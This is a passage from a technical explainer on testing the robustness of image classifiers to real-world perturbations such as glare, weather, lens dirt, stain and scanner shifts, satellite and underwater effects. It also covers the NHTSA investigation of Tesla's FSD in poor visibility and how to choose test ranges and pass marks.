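This veil lowers contrast much as fog does, but its effect does not depend on distance. If it adds 0.8 to the sign's white (0.9) and digits (0.1), their brightnesses become 1.7 and 0.9. The white is now less than twice as bright as the digits, down from nine times. Both values may also exceed what the sensor can record unless the camera shortens the exposure. Simple simulations paste a bright spot and a few coloured rings onto the photograph. A better one adds the veil to data that are still proportional to light, then applies exposure, noise and clipping.

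Many LED traffic lights and electronic speed-limit signs flicker too fast for people to notice. If a lamp gives 100 pulses of light per second, each lasting 2 milliseconds, a camera with a 1-millisecond exposure catches part of a pulse in only 30% of its frames. In the other 70%, the lamp looks switched off. A 10-millisecond exposure always catches a full pulse's worth of light, but it may overexpose the image in bright sun.

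Combining several frames does not always help. If a lamp pulses 90 times per second and the camera records 30 frames per second, each frame begins at the same point in the lamp's cycle, so the lamp can look dark in many frames in a row. To simulate flicker, a program picks a random starting point in the cycle and scales the lamp's brightness by the amount of light it emits during the exposure. Many sensors also expose their rows one after another, so part of an electronic sign can look lit and the rest dark. Simulating this effect requires a separate brightness calculation for each row.

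### Drops and dirt on the glass

A drop on the windscreen acts as a small, badly focused lens. It bends light from other parts of the scene into the camera, so that patch of the image shows a smeared mixture of road, sky and lamps. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a false sign produced this way, by a brake light reflected in drops. Simple simulations blur or distort round patches of the photograph, while physical ones trace the light through the curved surface of each drop.

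Dirt rarely has sharp edges in the picture because it is far out of focus. For the example camera, focused at 10 m and mounted 10 cm behind the windscreen, the defocus formula gives a blur disc 106 pixels wide for every point on the glass. The light from a distant sign passes through the windscreen in a beam about 4 mm wide. A speck of dirt 1 mm across blocks only about one-sixteenth of this beam and makes a faint grey patch. A lump of mud 5 mm across can block the whole beam and hide a sign completely.

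Overlays of sharply drawn mud exaggerate the effect of small specks. They can also miss the sign entirely, and the test then measures very little. For a classifier that receives cropped images of signs, a tester should record how much of each sign the dirt covers and report accuracy at each level of coverage.

ImageNet-C's spatter corruption imitates rain or mud on the lens. Becker and colleagues found that its error for the typical pixel rises from about 1% of the full range at level 1 to 14% at level 5. Even the strongest spatter changes pixel values less than the weakest fog does.

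### Traffic-sign classifiers in simulated weather

The most detailed test of sign classifiers under individual weather and lens conditions is still *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017). They used video of Belgian streets and similar scenes made in a game engine, then added the perturbations with a video-effects program. The dataset contains about 2.2 million images of 14 types of sign, with 12 kinds of perturbation at five levels.

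They trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 unaltered photographs and tested them on 3,334 signs for each perturbation and level. One was a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers, and the others used older methods based on brightness, colour or the direction of edges. The results differed greatly between perturbations:

- **Rain** did most of its damage to the convolutional network at level 1, because even the lightest setting filled the scene with drops. Higher levels added comparatively little.
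- **Snow** brought all the classifiers to a similar accuracy at the highest level.
- **Haze** had a fairly steady effect on the convolutional network across the levels but hurt the edge-based methods more and more.
- **Darkening** cost a few percent at most.
- **Overexposure** cost every classifier at least 27% at the highest level.
- **Dirt** did not always do more harm at higher levels, because the added patches often missed the sign.

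The good result for darkening is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work when driving at night. Before classification, a program subtracted each image's average brightness and divided by the spread of its brightness values, which almost completely cancels uniform darkening. Real darkness also brings noise, blur and glare from lamps. Rescaling cannot undo the clipping that overexposure causes.

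Temel and colleagues simulated haze by combining a semi-transparent gradient with changes in sharpness, exposure, brightness and contrast, and moved the gradient by hand in each frame to suggest depth. Because this method also does not follow the fog formula, their result is hard to convert into a visibility in metres.

In a second experiment, they added 3,080 altered images from the game engine to the training set. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on altered real photographs.

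| Perturbation | Convolutional network | Average of all seven classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Snow | +4.3 | +2.4 |
| Haze | +3.5 | +2.2 |
| Darkening | +2.6 | +2.1 |
| Dirty lens | +3.1 | +2.3 |
| Shadow | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Overexposure | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Accuracy under haze improved even though the added images contained no haze. Temel and colleagues suggest that training on blur and overexposure helped, since haze resembles both. But the gains may have come from the variety of the added images rather than the weather effects. The game engine supplied 220 different pictures of each sign type. When the team instead added altered versions of only 20 real photographs per type, all already in the training set, average accuracy fell by 0.45 points. Training on unaltered pictures from the game engine would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

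These classifiers are far weaker than current ones, so the size of their losses is mainly of historical interest. Zhao and colleagues warn that high benchmark accuracy may not carry over to real driving. Separate accuracy figures for rain, snow, glare and dirt are still hard to find for current sign classifiers. A team that needs them will have to run its own test, preferably one that measures fog by visibility and dirt by the share of the sign it covers.

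### Weather from image-generating models

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture, usually guided by a written description. It can show snow lying on a car roof or settling in an animal's fur, which an overlay cannot, but a description such as "a dog in snow" gives little control over how much snow appears.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) builds on diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion to increase snow, or another change, gradually. It tests more than 40 ImageNet classifiers, so its images show everyday objects rather than mainly road scenes. How much accuracy fell depended on the type and strength of the change. One classifier might fail at every level of snow, and another only when snow covers much of the object.

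Gradual changes reveal differences that a single average hides. Take two classifiers with these made-up accuracies as the snow increases:

| Classifier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 84% | 60% | 28% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 70% |

A is the better choice for a place with light snow, and B for one with frequent blizzards.

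The main danger of adding weather with a generative model is that the model can also change the object. It may turn a wolf into a husky or a 60 on a speed-limit sign into an 80, and a correct prediction is then marked wrong because the label no longer matches the image. Suppose accuracy falls from 85% to 70% in heavy snow, and human reviewers find that 6% of the snowy images no longer show the labeled object. If the classifier was marked wrong on all of these, its accuracy on the valid images is 70 ÷ 94, or 74.5%, so the real drop is 10.5 points rather than 15.

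Human inspection is the most reliable check, but it is slow for thousands of images. A second network can compare each image with its class name and reject poor matches. But snow may also make that network less accurate, in which case it rejects valid but difficult images and makes the test too easy. People can detect this by inspecting a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected images.

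For road signs, a safer method is to let the model generate the surroundings and to add fog, drops or dirt to the sign itself with the physical formulas, which cannot change one digit into another. Leaving the sign untouched could also protect the label, but the sign would then look clean and dry in a snowstorm.

A classifier may do worse on generated pictures than on photographs even without snow, so a robustness test should measure the accuracy drop by comparing generated pictures with and without the weather.

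### The US investigation of Tesla's driving software

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software behaves in glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD steers and brakes the car under the driver's supervision and uses only cameras to observe the road. The investigation covers the whole system, including the tracking of other vehicles, the warnings and the driver's response, so it does not measure the accuracy of an image classifier.

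NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

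NHTSA's case is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency is examining six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

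In June 2024, Tesla began updating its detection of poor visibility. By the company's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may also have led to under-reporting of crashes. The count therefore cannot show how often FSD fails in fog, and estimating that would also require the distance driven in fog.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear, such as airborne particles or light sources that prevent the system from classifying objects properly. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

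NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Distance is more useful to a driver than an accuracy drop. For example, if a classifier needs 20% of the original contrast and visibility is 100 m, the fog formula gives a maximum classification distance of about 54 m. A car at 100 km/h covers that distance in just under two seconds.

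The letter also covers the classifier that decides whether the view is too poor. NHTSA asks for its numbers of correct and false alarms, its alarm threshold, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training data. A low threshold catches more bad views but causes more false alarms. If 2% of views are bad, and the classifier catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 2% of good views, about half of its alarms are false. Drivers may then learn to ignore the alarms.

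Tesla claims that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Working from raw sensor data could keep detail that the image signal processor would discard, but it cannot recover detail from a saturated pixel.

The latest official document is NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, including those on photon-counting and the individual crashes. The deadline for the questions about detection distances remained 12 August. As of 5 December 2026, there were no reports that the investigation had been closed or had led to a recall.

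## Medical, satellite and underwater images

A list of corruptions designed for everyday photographs can be poorly suited to other tasks. *From Code to Field* (2025) applies such a list to networks that diagnose mango leaf diseases. The list includes fog, frost and snow, although mango trees grow in warm climates where it rarely snows. It leaves out dew, dust and shade from other leaves, which are common in orchards.

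Testing on perturbations that cannot occur can also lead a team to choose the wrong network. Three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C (snow, frost and fog) do not occur in microscope images. Suppose network A scores 90% on each of the other 12 and 50% on these three, while network B scores 86% and 80%. Over all 15, A averages 82.0% and B averages 84.8%. A team that chose by this average would pick B, although A makes fewer errors on every corruption that can occur in microscope images.

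A tester can build a better list of perturbations by tracing the image from the object to the label and asking the people who take the pictures what goes wrong at each step.

### Tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from slices of tissue a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. A technician preserves the tissue, cuts it, lays a slice on glass and colours it with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide through a microscope, and a program cuts the huge image into patches for the classifier.

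The colours of a stained tissue slice depend on the batch of dye, the staining time and the thickness of the slice, since a thicker slice holds more dye. If the slice folds, light passes through several layers and the fold appears as a dark band. Air trapped under the cover glass makes a bubble with a sharp edge and often a blurred interior. Scanners also differ in colour, sharpness, compression and processing, much as consumer cameras do.

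Testers can create faults in microscope slides by hand. For *GrandQC*, a technician gently pulled tissue slices to fold them, placed cover glasses badly to trap air, and added threads, fingerprints, drops of glue and pen marks. The 318 slides were used to test software that finds damaged areas, so the results don't measure how much these faults reduce diagnostic accuracy.

In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, researchers used digital imitations of artefacts to test a prostate cancer detector on six datasets from four institutions. Every type of artefact could substantially reduce the detector's performance if it was severe enough. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, found that nine corruptions roughly doubled the error of various networks. Huang, Zhang and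 colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation*, extended the list to 21 by tracing each corruption to a physical cause between tissue preparation and imaging.

An accuracy test should exclude image patches whose only tumour cells are hidden under a fold or bubble, just as it should exclude road signs covered in snow.

### Simulating a change of stain

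To simulate a different stain, a test can estimate how much of each dye is present at every pixel, change the amounts separately and calculate the new colour. Changing the hue of the whole picture imitates a different stain poorly, because a laboratory can use more of one dye without changing the other.

Dyes absorb light, and each additional layer of dye removes the same share of what is left. The logarithm turns these repeated multiplications into a sum:

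density = −log₁₀(pixel value ÷ value of bare glass)
density = H × absorption of haematoxylin + E × absorption of eosin

H and E are the amounts of the two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. The second equation holds separately for red, green and blue. Widely used absorption values for these three colours are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.29 for haematoxylin and 0.07, 0.99 and 0.11 for eosin. Three equations with two unknowns rarely have an exact solution, so the program finds the H and E that fit best. It then multiplies each by its own factor and reverses the calculation.

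The table shows two pixels before and after a 20% increase in haematoxylin, with bare glass at 255.

| Pixel | H | E | Red, green, blue before | Red, green, blue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 0.6 | 0.2 | 101, 61, 162 | 84, 51, 150 |
| Surrounding tissue | 0 | 0.3 | 243, 129, 236 | 243, 129, 236 |

The nucleus darkens and the pink tissue stays the same, which no overall change of hue or brightness would achieve.

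Fixed absorption values separate the dyes imperfectly, because another manufacturer's eosin may absorb slightly different colours. Strictly speaking, this method also applies to light rather than to finished pixel values, as do the formulas for blur and fog.

### Camelyon17: the same diagnosis at another hospital

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests with real distribution shifts, includes a version of the Camelyon17 dataset with about 450,000 patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Half the patches do, so guessing would score 50%.

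The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on slide patches from three hospitals. It correctly labelled 93.2% of held-out patches from those hospitals, 84.9% of patches from a fourth hospital and 70.3% from a fifth, which they had chosen because its slides looked the most different. Across ten training runs with different random starting points, accuracy at the fifth hospital varied widely (standard deviation 6.4 points).

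The 22.9-point gap reflects more than differences in stains and scanners. The hospitals also have different patients, and the 93.2% is optimistic because it comes from patches of the same 30 slides as the training patches. But the gap is not only due to the fifth hospital's slides being harder to classify, since accuracy on nine of its ten slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9% when the researchers moved the tenth into the training set.

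Colour seems to account for much of the gap. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, randomly varied the two stains in the training patches. Accuracy at the new hospital reached 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best result without this step. The method doesn't address differences between patients, so a gain this large would be surprising if those differences were the main cause.

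A model retrained in much the same way as the original still does worse on images from hospitals outside its training data. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a new DenseNet-121 scored 96.6% on patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the other two. Because it used the same architecture as the original and a similar training procedure, this result does not show how current pathology models would perform.

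### One slide on five scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned the same 384 breast cancer slides on five machines, two of them the same model, to isolate the scanner's effect. They tested 13 pathology foundation models, which turn tissue images into embeddings, and a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. For each network, they trained small classifiers on a separate public collection to predict tumour grade and three markers that guide treatment.

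The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. AUC stayed similar across scanners for most models, but the scores shifted. If three patients get scores of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70 on one scanner and 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60 on another, their order is the same, so the AUC does not change. But with a threshold of 0.5, the first scanner gives two positive results and the second gives one.

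The labels therefore depended on the scanner. Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement among the labels from the five scanners with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would give. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the model and the task.

Another test used a slide's embedding from one scanner to search for the most similar embedding from another. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, the search found the same slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5 embeddings but only 25.8% with Phikon-v2 embeddings. Nearly every search succeeded between the two scanners of the same model, so replacing a scanner with an identical one is much safer than changing the make.

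Larger and newer models were not consistently more stable. The two most stable models were trained on captioned images, but they were not the best at the medical tasks. As with the CLIP model trained only for stability, stable embeddings did not guarantee accuracy. The ResNet-50's embeddings moved least between scanners because they were all close together, and its predictions were among the worst.

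### Stain against scanner

Researchers can compare the effects of stain and scanner using PLISM, a public set of slides. It contains 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, which gives 91 combinations. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports how often seven foundation models matched a patch with its counterpart among 256 candidates.

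| What changed | Original models | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 75.2–97.8% | 99.1–99.7% |
| Stain | 56.0–83.0% | 88.3–93.1% |

Every model had more trouble with a new stain than with a new scanner, but some of the mismatches between stains come from differences in the tissue. One slice can be scanned on seven scanners, whereas each stain needs its own slice, and neighbouring slices do not contain exactly the same cells.

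The fine-tuning taught each model to give matching patches similar embeddings. It worked on scanners and stains that were absent from training, although the tissue was the same. The researchers also used PathoROB, a benchmark from Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, who had found weaknesses in all 20 models they tested with images from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index looks at the images with the most similar embeddings:

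robustness index = same class, other hospital ÷ (same class, other hospital + other class, same hospital)

An index below 0.5 means the hospital influences these matches more than the tissue does. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.47 to 0.84, and the other six models reached about 0.9. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep. Average performance on other benchmarks also improved, but the confidence of several models became less reliable.

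*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) concludes that a proper correction for a new scanner has to alter the network's inner layers, even though its plots of the embeddings suggest that a simpler correction should work. In those plots, a new scanner appears to move all the embeddings in roughly the same direction by the same amount, so subtracting that shift should undo the change.

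### X-rays, skin photographs and endoscopy

An X-ray image has shot noise, as a photograph does, so a lower dose makes it noisier. The body also scatters X-rays, which lowers contrast, and wires or pacemakers can cover part of the lung. Mirroring, a common augmentation for photographs, changes the medical finding in a chest X-ray because it puts the heart on the wrong side.

Skin photographs often contain hair, ruler marks, ink, and bubbles in the gel under the magnifier. If doctors mostly mark suspicious moles, a network can learn to associate ink with cancer, much as it can be misled by traces of image processing.

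An endoscope's lamp moves with its camera, and its light reflects off wet tissue as bright white spots. Liquid, bubbles or blood can also cover the lens. Some endoscopes record red, green and blue one after another, so a quick movement splits an edge into three coloured copies. A tester can simulate this by shifting the colour channels relative to each other, rather than applying ordinary motion blur, which moves all three together.

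### MedMNIST-C

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) covers 12 medical image datasets and uses a set of corruptions chosen for each kind of image, with each corruption applied at five severities. All 12 datasets get JPEG compression, pixelation and contrast changes, and nearly all get brightness changes. The table shows the other corruptions.

| Images | Noise | Blur | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
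| Stained tissue, blood cells | – | Defocus, motion | Colour saturation, stain deposits, bubbles |
| Chest X-rays, abdominal CT scans | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | Gamma correction |
| Skin | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Defocus, motion, zoom | Black corners, text from the camera |
| Photographs of the retina | Gaussian, speckle | Defocus, motion | – |
| Retinal scans (OCT) | Speckle | Defocus, motion | – |
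| High-throughput cell microscopy | Impulse | Gaussian | – |
| Breast ultrasound | Speckle | Motion | – |

Even this list omits tissue folds and endoscopy images. It also omits separate changes to the two stains, although colour differences between hospitals probably do more harm than bubbles.

Some diseases are much rarer than others, so Di Salvo and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. The table gives averages over the 12 datasets. The last column compares errors on corrupted images with AlexNet's, as the mCE does.

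| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Errors relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 points | 100% |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 points | 93% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 points | 132% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 points | 115% |
| ViT-Base (vision transformer) | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 points | 76% |

On MedMNIST-C, ResNet-50 made about a third more errors than AlexNet, but on ImageNet-C it makes about a quarter fewer. A hospital that chose a network by its ImageNet-C score could therefore pick one that does worse on medical images. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the size of the training sets matters. The smallest medical training set has only 546 images, while ImageNet has more than a million.

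The medical corruptions were more useful for testing than for training. Training a ResNet-18 on the same corruptions used in the test raised its average AUC by 9.2 points. Training it on some groups of corruptions and testing it on the others raised AUC by 4.0 points, nearly the same as the 3.9 points from RandAugment, a general augmentation method. Researchers still use the benchmark's software, for example on images of blood cells in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (2026).

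### What changes in a picture from above

**Haze** in satellite images follows the fog formula, but a simulation doesn't need a depth map because light from every part of the image crosses nearly the same thickness of air. The simulation should treat colours differently, because very fine particles scatter blue light about four times as strongly as red. Real haze is also patchy, for example downwind of a fire.

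**Cloud** can be thin enough to see through or thick enough to hide the ground completely. It also casts a shadow, usually some distance from the cloud in the image, which a test omits if it only overlays white patches.

**Missing scan lines** come from a fault in the satellite Landsat 7, which scanned the ground with a moving mirror. In 2003, the device that compensated for the satellite's forward motion failed. The scan then followed a zigzag, which left wedge-shaped gaps that widened towards the sides of each scene and covered about 22% of it.

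**Resolution** changes with the height of the aircraft or the choice of satellite. A drone camera with the 8 mm lens and 3-micrometre pixels from the earlier examples records 3.75 cm of ground per pixel from a height of 100 metres. A 4.5-metre car is 120 pixels long at that height and 40 pixels long at 300 metres. In a satellite image with 10-metre pixels, the car is smaller than one pixel, and no classifier can recognise its type.

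**Band misalignment** occurs because many satellites record each colour, or band, at a slightly different moment. Software aligns the bands so that the ground matches, but moving objects stay out of place. If two bands are recorded half a second apart, an airliner flying at 250 metres per second moves 125 metres between them, or 12.5 pixels if each pixel covers 10 metres. Testers simulate an error in the alignment itself by shifting only one band, by a fraction of a pixel or more.

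### REOBench

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests foundation models for satellite and aerial images under 12 corruptions, each at five severities. Three imitate environmental conditions (haze, cloud, and changes in brightness and contrast), six imitate problems in the sensor or in data transfer, and three rotate, rescale or shift the image. One of the benchmark's six tasks is classification, in which models name the type of scene in images from the AID dataset.

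The table shows three models. GeoRSCLIP learned from captioned images, and SatMAE++ learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Li and colleagues trained a final layer on top of each. They used VHM, a language model that accepts images, without further training.

| Perturbation | GeoRSCLIP (large) | SatMAE++ | VHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.4% | 80.6% |
| Cloud | 96.5% | 82.6% | 80.7% |
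| Haze | 96.0% | 62.6% | 79.6% |
| Data gaps | 95.6% | 60.7% | 80.8% |
| Compression | 92.3% | 62.7% | 76.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.2% | 75.8% | 72.6% |
| Motion blur | 71.0% | 29.4% | 59.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 91.8% | 67.5% | 76.7% |

VHM had the smallest average accuracy drop of all the models compared, 3.9 points. GeoRSCLIP lost 5.6 points but was still more accurate than VHM under all 12 corruptions, so a buyer who compared only the drops would pick the worse classifier.

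Across the comparison, models that learned by filling in hidden parts of images lost 12 to 29 points, those that learned from captions lost 5 to 8, and the language models lost 4 to 5. Li and colleagues argue that filling in pixels makes a model attend to fine detail, which corruptions damage, while learning from captions makes it attend to the content of the scene. This explanation is plausible, but the groups also differ in their training images.

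Ordinary motion blur harmed GeoRSCLIP the most, while perturbations specific to overhead images did little harm. This result depends on the settings, since thick enough cloud would hide any scene. A specialised test can also simulate a fault that belongs to a different device. *REOBench* adds gaps like those in Landsat 7 images to high-resolution images from other cameras, although Landsat 7's pixels each cover 30 metres of ground. It does not test band misalignment, because its shifts move all the colours together.

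*ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, found smaller losses in a different task, labelling every pixel in an image. It applied six families of corruptions to eight remote-sensing datasets. Its method's score, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 57.3% on clean images to 54.7% on corrupted ones.

### Underwater images

Water removes red light much faster than green or blue, and it scatters daylight or lamplight back into the camera. The usual model is the fog formula with separate values for each colour:

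I = J × e^(−βd) + B × (1 − e^(−βd))

B is the brightness of the water itself, and the other symbols mean the same as for fog. The table uses plausible values for clear seawater and a pale object (J = 0.8) 5 metres away.

| Colour | β per metre | Share of the object's light that arrives | B | Recorded brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.35 | 17% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Green | 0.07 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.68 |
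| Blue | 0.04 | 82% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Pale objects look blue-green underwater. The fog in ImageNet-C lowers contrast equally in all colours, so it cannot reproduce this colour shift. A fish classifier that relies on orange stripes could therefore pass a fog test and still fail on underwater images.

Water weakens sunlight on its way down to the object as well as on its way from the object to the camera. With these values, only 3% of the red light reaches a depth of 10 metres, and 0.5% is left after another 5 metres to the camera. A pixel that would have collected 10,000 electrons from red light collects about 52. With a read noise of 5 electrons, its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 100 to about 6. As with vignetting, a simulation should therefore weaken the light before it adds sensor noise.

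The values vary with the type of water. Near coasts, substances from decaying plants absorb blue light, so the picture turns green or brown. More accurate versions of the model also use separate β values for scattered light and light from the object. If the diver or vehicle carries a lamp, its light travels through the water to the object and back, and particles close to the lens appear as blurred white discs.

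To test a classifier with this model, a tester needs clean images with known distances. Close-range photographs work best, because a picture taken through several metres of water has already lost some of its red, and adding the effect again would simulate a greater distance than intended.

### A leaf classifier for farms

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, built a small network for phones that distinguishes 12 healthy and diseased conditions of radish, potato and pointed gourd. It scored 99.57% on clean test images from Bangladesh. The team then applied five corruptions at five severities:

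- **JPEG compression** left accuracy above 95% up to level 4 and lowered it to 67.8% at level 5.
- **Blur** left it above 90% up to level 4 and lowered it to 64.1% at level 5.
- **Noise** did little harm at level 2 (97.1%), but accuracy fell to 67.3% at level 3 and 20.2% at level 5.
- **Darkening** lowered it to 23.2% at level 5.
- **Brightening** lowered it to 90.2% at level 1 and 23.9% at level 5. Its average drop of 43.2 points was the largest of the five.

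The result reflects how the team collected the pictures. They photographed harvested specimens in controlled light, so the network never learned to handle large changes in exposure. The stored images were already JPEGs, which may explain why further compression mattered less. Farmers will use their phones in bright sun and deep shade every day, so the two brightness changes are more worrying than their place in a general list suggests.

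Accuracy on clean images did not reveal the problem. In a separate comparison, removing data augmentation raised the network's clean score by 0.16 points. Mandal and colleagues kept the augmentation because they expected field conditions to be more varied. Their test still does not account for differences in background. The specimens lay on a plain surface, while leaves in a field overlap and have soil and weeds behind them.

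### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Ecologists leave automatic cameras in forests and savannas to count animals. Each camera photographs nearly the same background every time, but angle and lighting differ between cameras. At night, many switch to infrared and record only shades of grey. Plants grow in front of the lens, and animals are often blurred or only partly visible.

*WILDS* includes 203,029 images from 323 camera traps, with 182 labels. About a third of the images are labeled "empty". The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on images from 243 of the cameras, then tested it on new images from those cameras and on images from 48 others.

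| Measure | Same cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |

The F1 score for a species combines the share of its pictures that the network identifies correctly with the share of the network's identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages this score over all species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common turkey. Accuracy fell by only 4 points because most images are empty or show common animals. The 16-point fall in macro F1 matters more to an ecologist looking for endangered species.

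As with the hospitals, the new sites also have different backgrounds and a different mix of animals, so the gap reflects a distribution shift that includes perturbations. Gao and colleagues addressed the backgrounds by cutting animals out of training pictures and pasting them into pictures from other cameras that had recorded the same species. They kept to these cameras because the habitat helps to identify an animal. An elephant may appear in many different savannas but not in a Guatemalan forest. The method raised macro F1 at new sites to 36.5, compared with 33.3 for the best result without it.

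## Choosing ranges, combinations and pass marks for a test

To turn a list of plausible perturbations into a test, a team has to decide how strong each one gets, which ones occur together and how many errors it can accept. For a traffic-sign classifier, the steps could be:

1. List the operating conditions, meaning where, when and with what equipment the classifier will work. An example is "public roads, day and night, visibility of at least 100 m, signs at least 20 pixels wide".
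2. Choose the perturbations that occur in those conditions and measure how strong they get.
3. Check that people can still name the object in the perturbed images.
4. Fix the measure, the pass mark and the number of images.
5. Run clean and perturbed images through the same software, weights and chip that customers will get.
6. Compare the result with the pass mark. If the classifier fails and the team changes it, test the new version on fresh images.

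A team has to set the pass mark before it sees the results, because after seeing a score of 91% it can easily persuade itself that 90% was always enough.

### Measured ranges and recognisable images

The best way to choose ranges is to log exposure time, amplification and temperature on a few pilot cameras and test the values that occur. ImageNet-C's five severity levels are a poor substitute because they were not set from measurements, and the same level is not equally severe across corruptions.

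Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, set ranges without field data. They set each perturbation's lower limit at the strength where a standard network's accuracy began to fall, and its upper limit where the image became visually disturbing to people. This avoids testing harmless settings, but it does not show which strengths occur in use.

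*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, requires each severity of its artificial rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather images on selected measures of appearance. This keeps the weather realistic but leaves out the most extreme tenth at each end, so a safety test would need separate cases for the heaviest rain.

The upper limit also depends on what people can recognise. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. A fairer way to set the limit is to show perturbed images to people who have not seen the clean versions and keep only the settings at which nearly all of them name the object correctly.

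Shen et al. (2025), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, compared networks with people over continuous ranges of corruption instead of a few fixed levels, and found weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed. Some corruptions had similar effects on people, so a team may be able to reuse one set of human results for several of them.

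An image that people cannot name may still contain enough information for a classifier. In Li et al. (2025), *LAION-C*, the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers on strongly altered images. A team that uses images people cannot name needs some way other than human recognition to confirm that the labels are valid.

### The order of perturbations

Blurring an image and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then blurring. For example, a test might use noise with a standard deviation of 10 and a small blur kernel with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the program adds the noise last, the noise keeps its standard deviation of 10. If it blurs last, the averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation to 10 × √(0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25²), or about 6.1.

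A test that combines perturbations should normally apply them in the order they occur in a real system: weather, lens and motion blur, sensor noise, image processing, compression, decoding and resizing. Adding sensor noise before lens blur is unrealistic because the lens blurs the light before the sensor records it. Blur can follow noise when it has a different cause, such as a noise filter that blurs the recorded image.

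### When losses do not add up

Suppose a classifier scores 95% on clean images, 85.5% with blur and 76% with noise. Subtracting both drops from 95% gives a predicted score of 66.5% with blur and noise together. If the perturbations act independently, 90% of the correct answers survive blur and 80% survive noise, so the predicted score is 95% × 0.9 × 0.8 = 68.4%.

The effect of combined faults can differ from what their separate effects would predict. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026), a robot-control model often failed when both the lighting and the camera's viewpoint were wrong. Correcting only the lighting lowered the estimated probability of failure by 0.04, and correcting only the viewpoint lowered it by 0.19. Correcting both lowered it by 0.86, because either fault was enough to make the robot fail. Interactions can also make a small fault worse. In *SysNoise*,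 8-bit rounding reduced accuracy far more in combination with other faults than alone.

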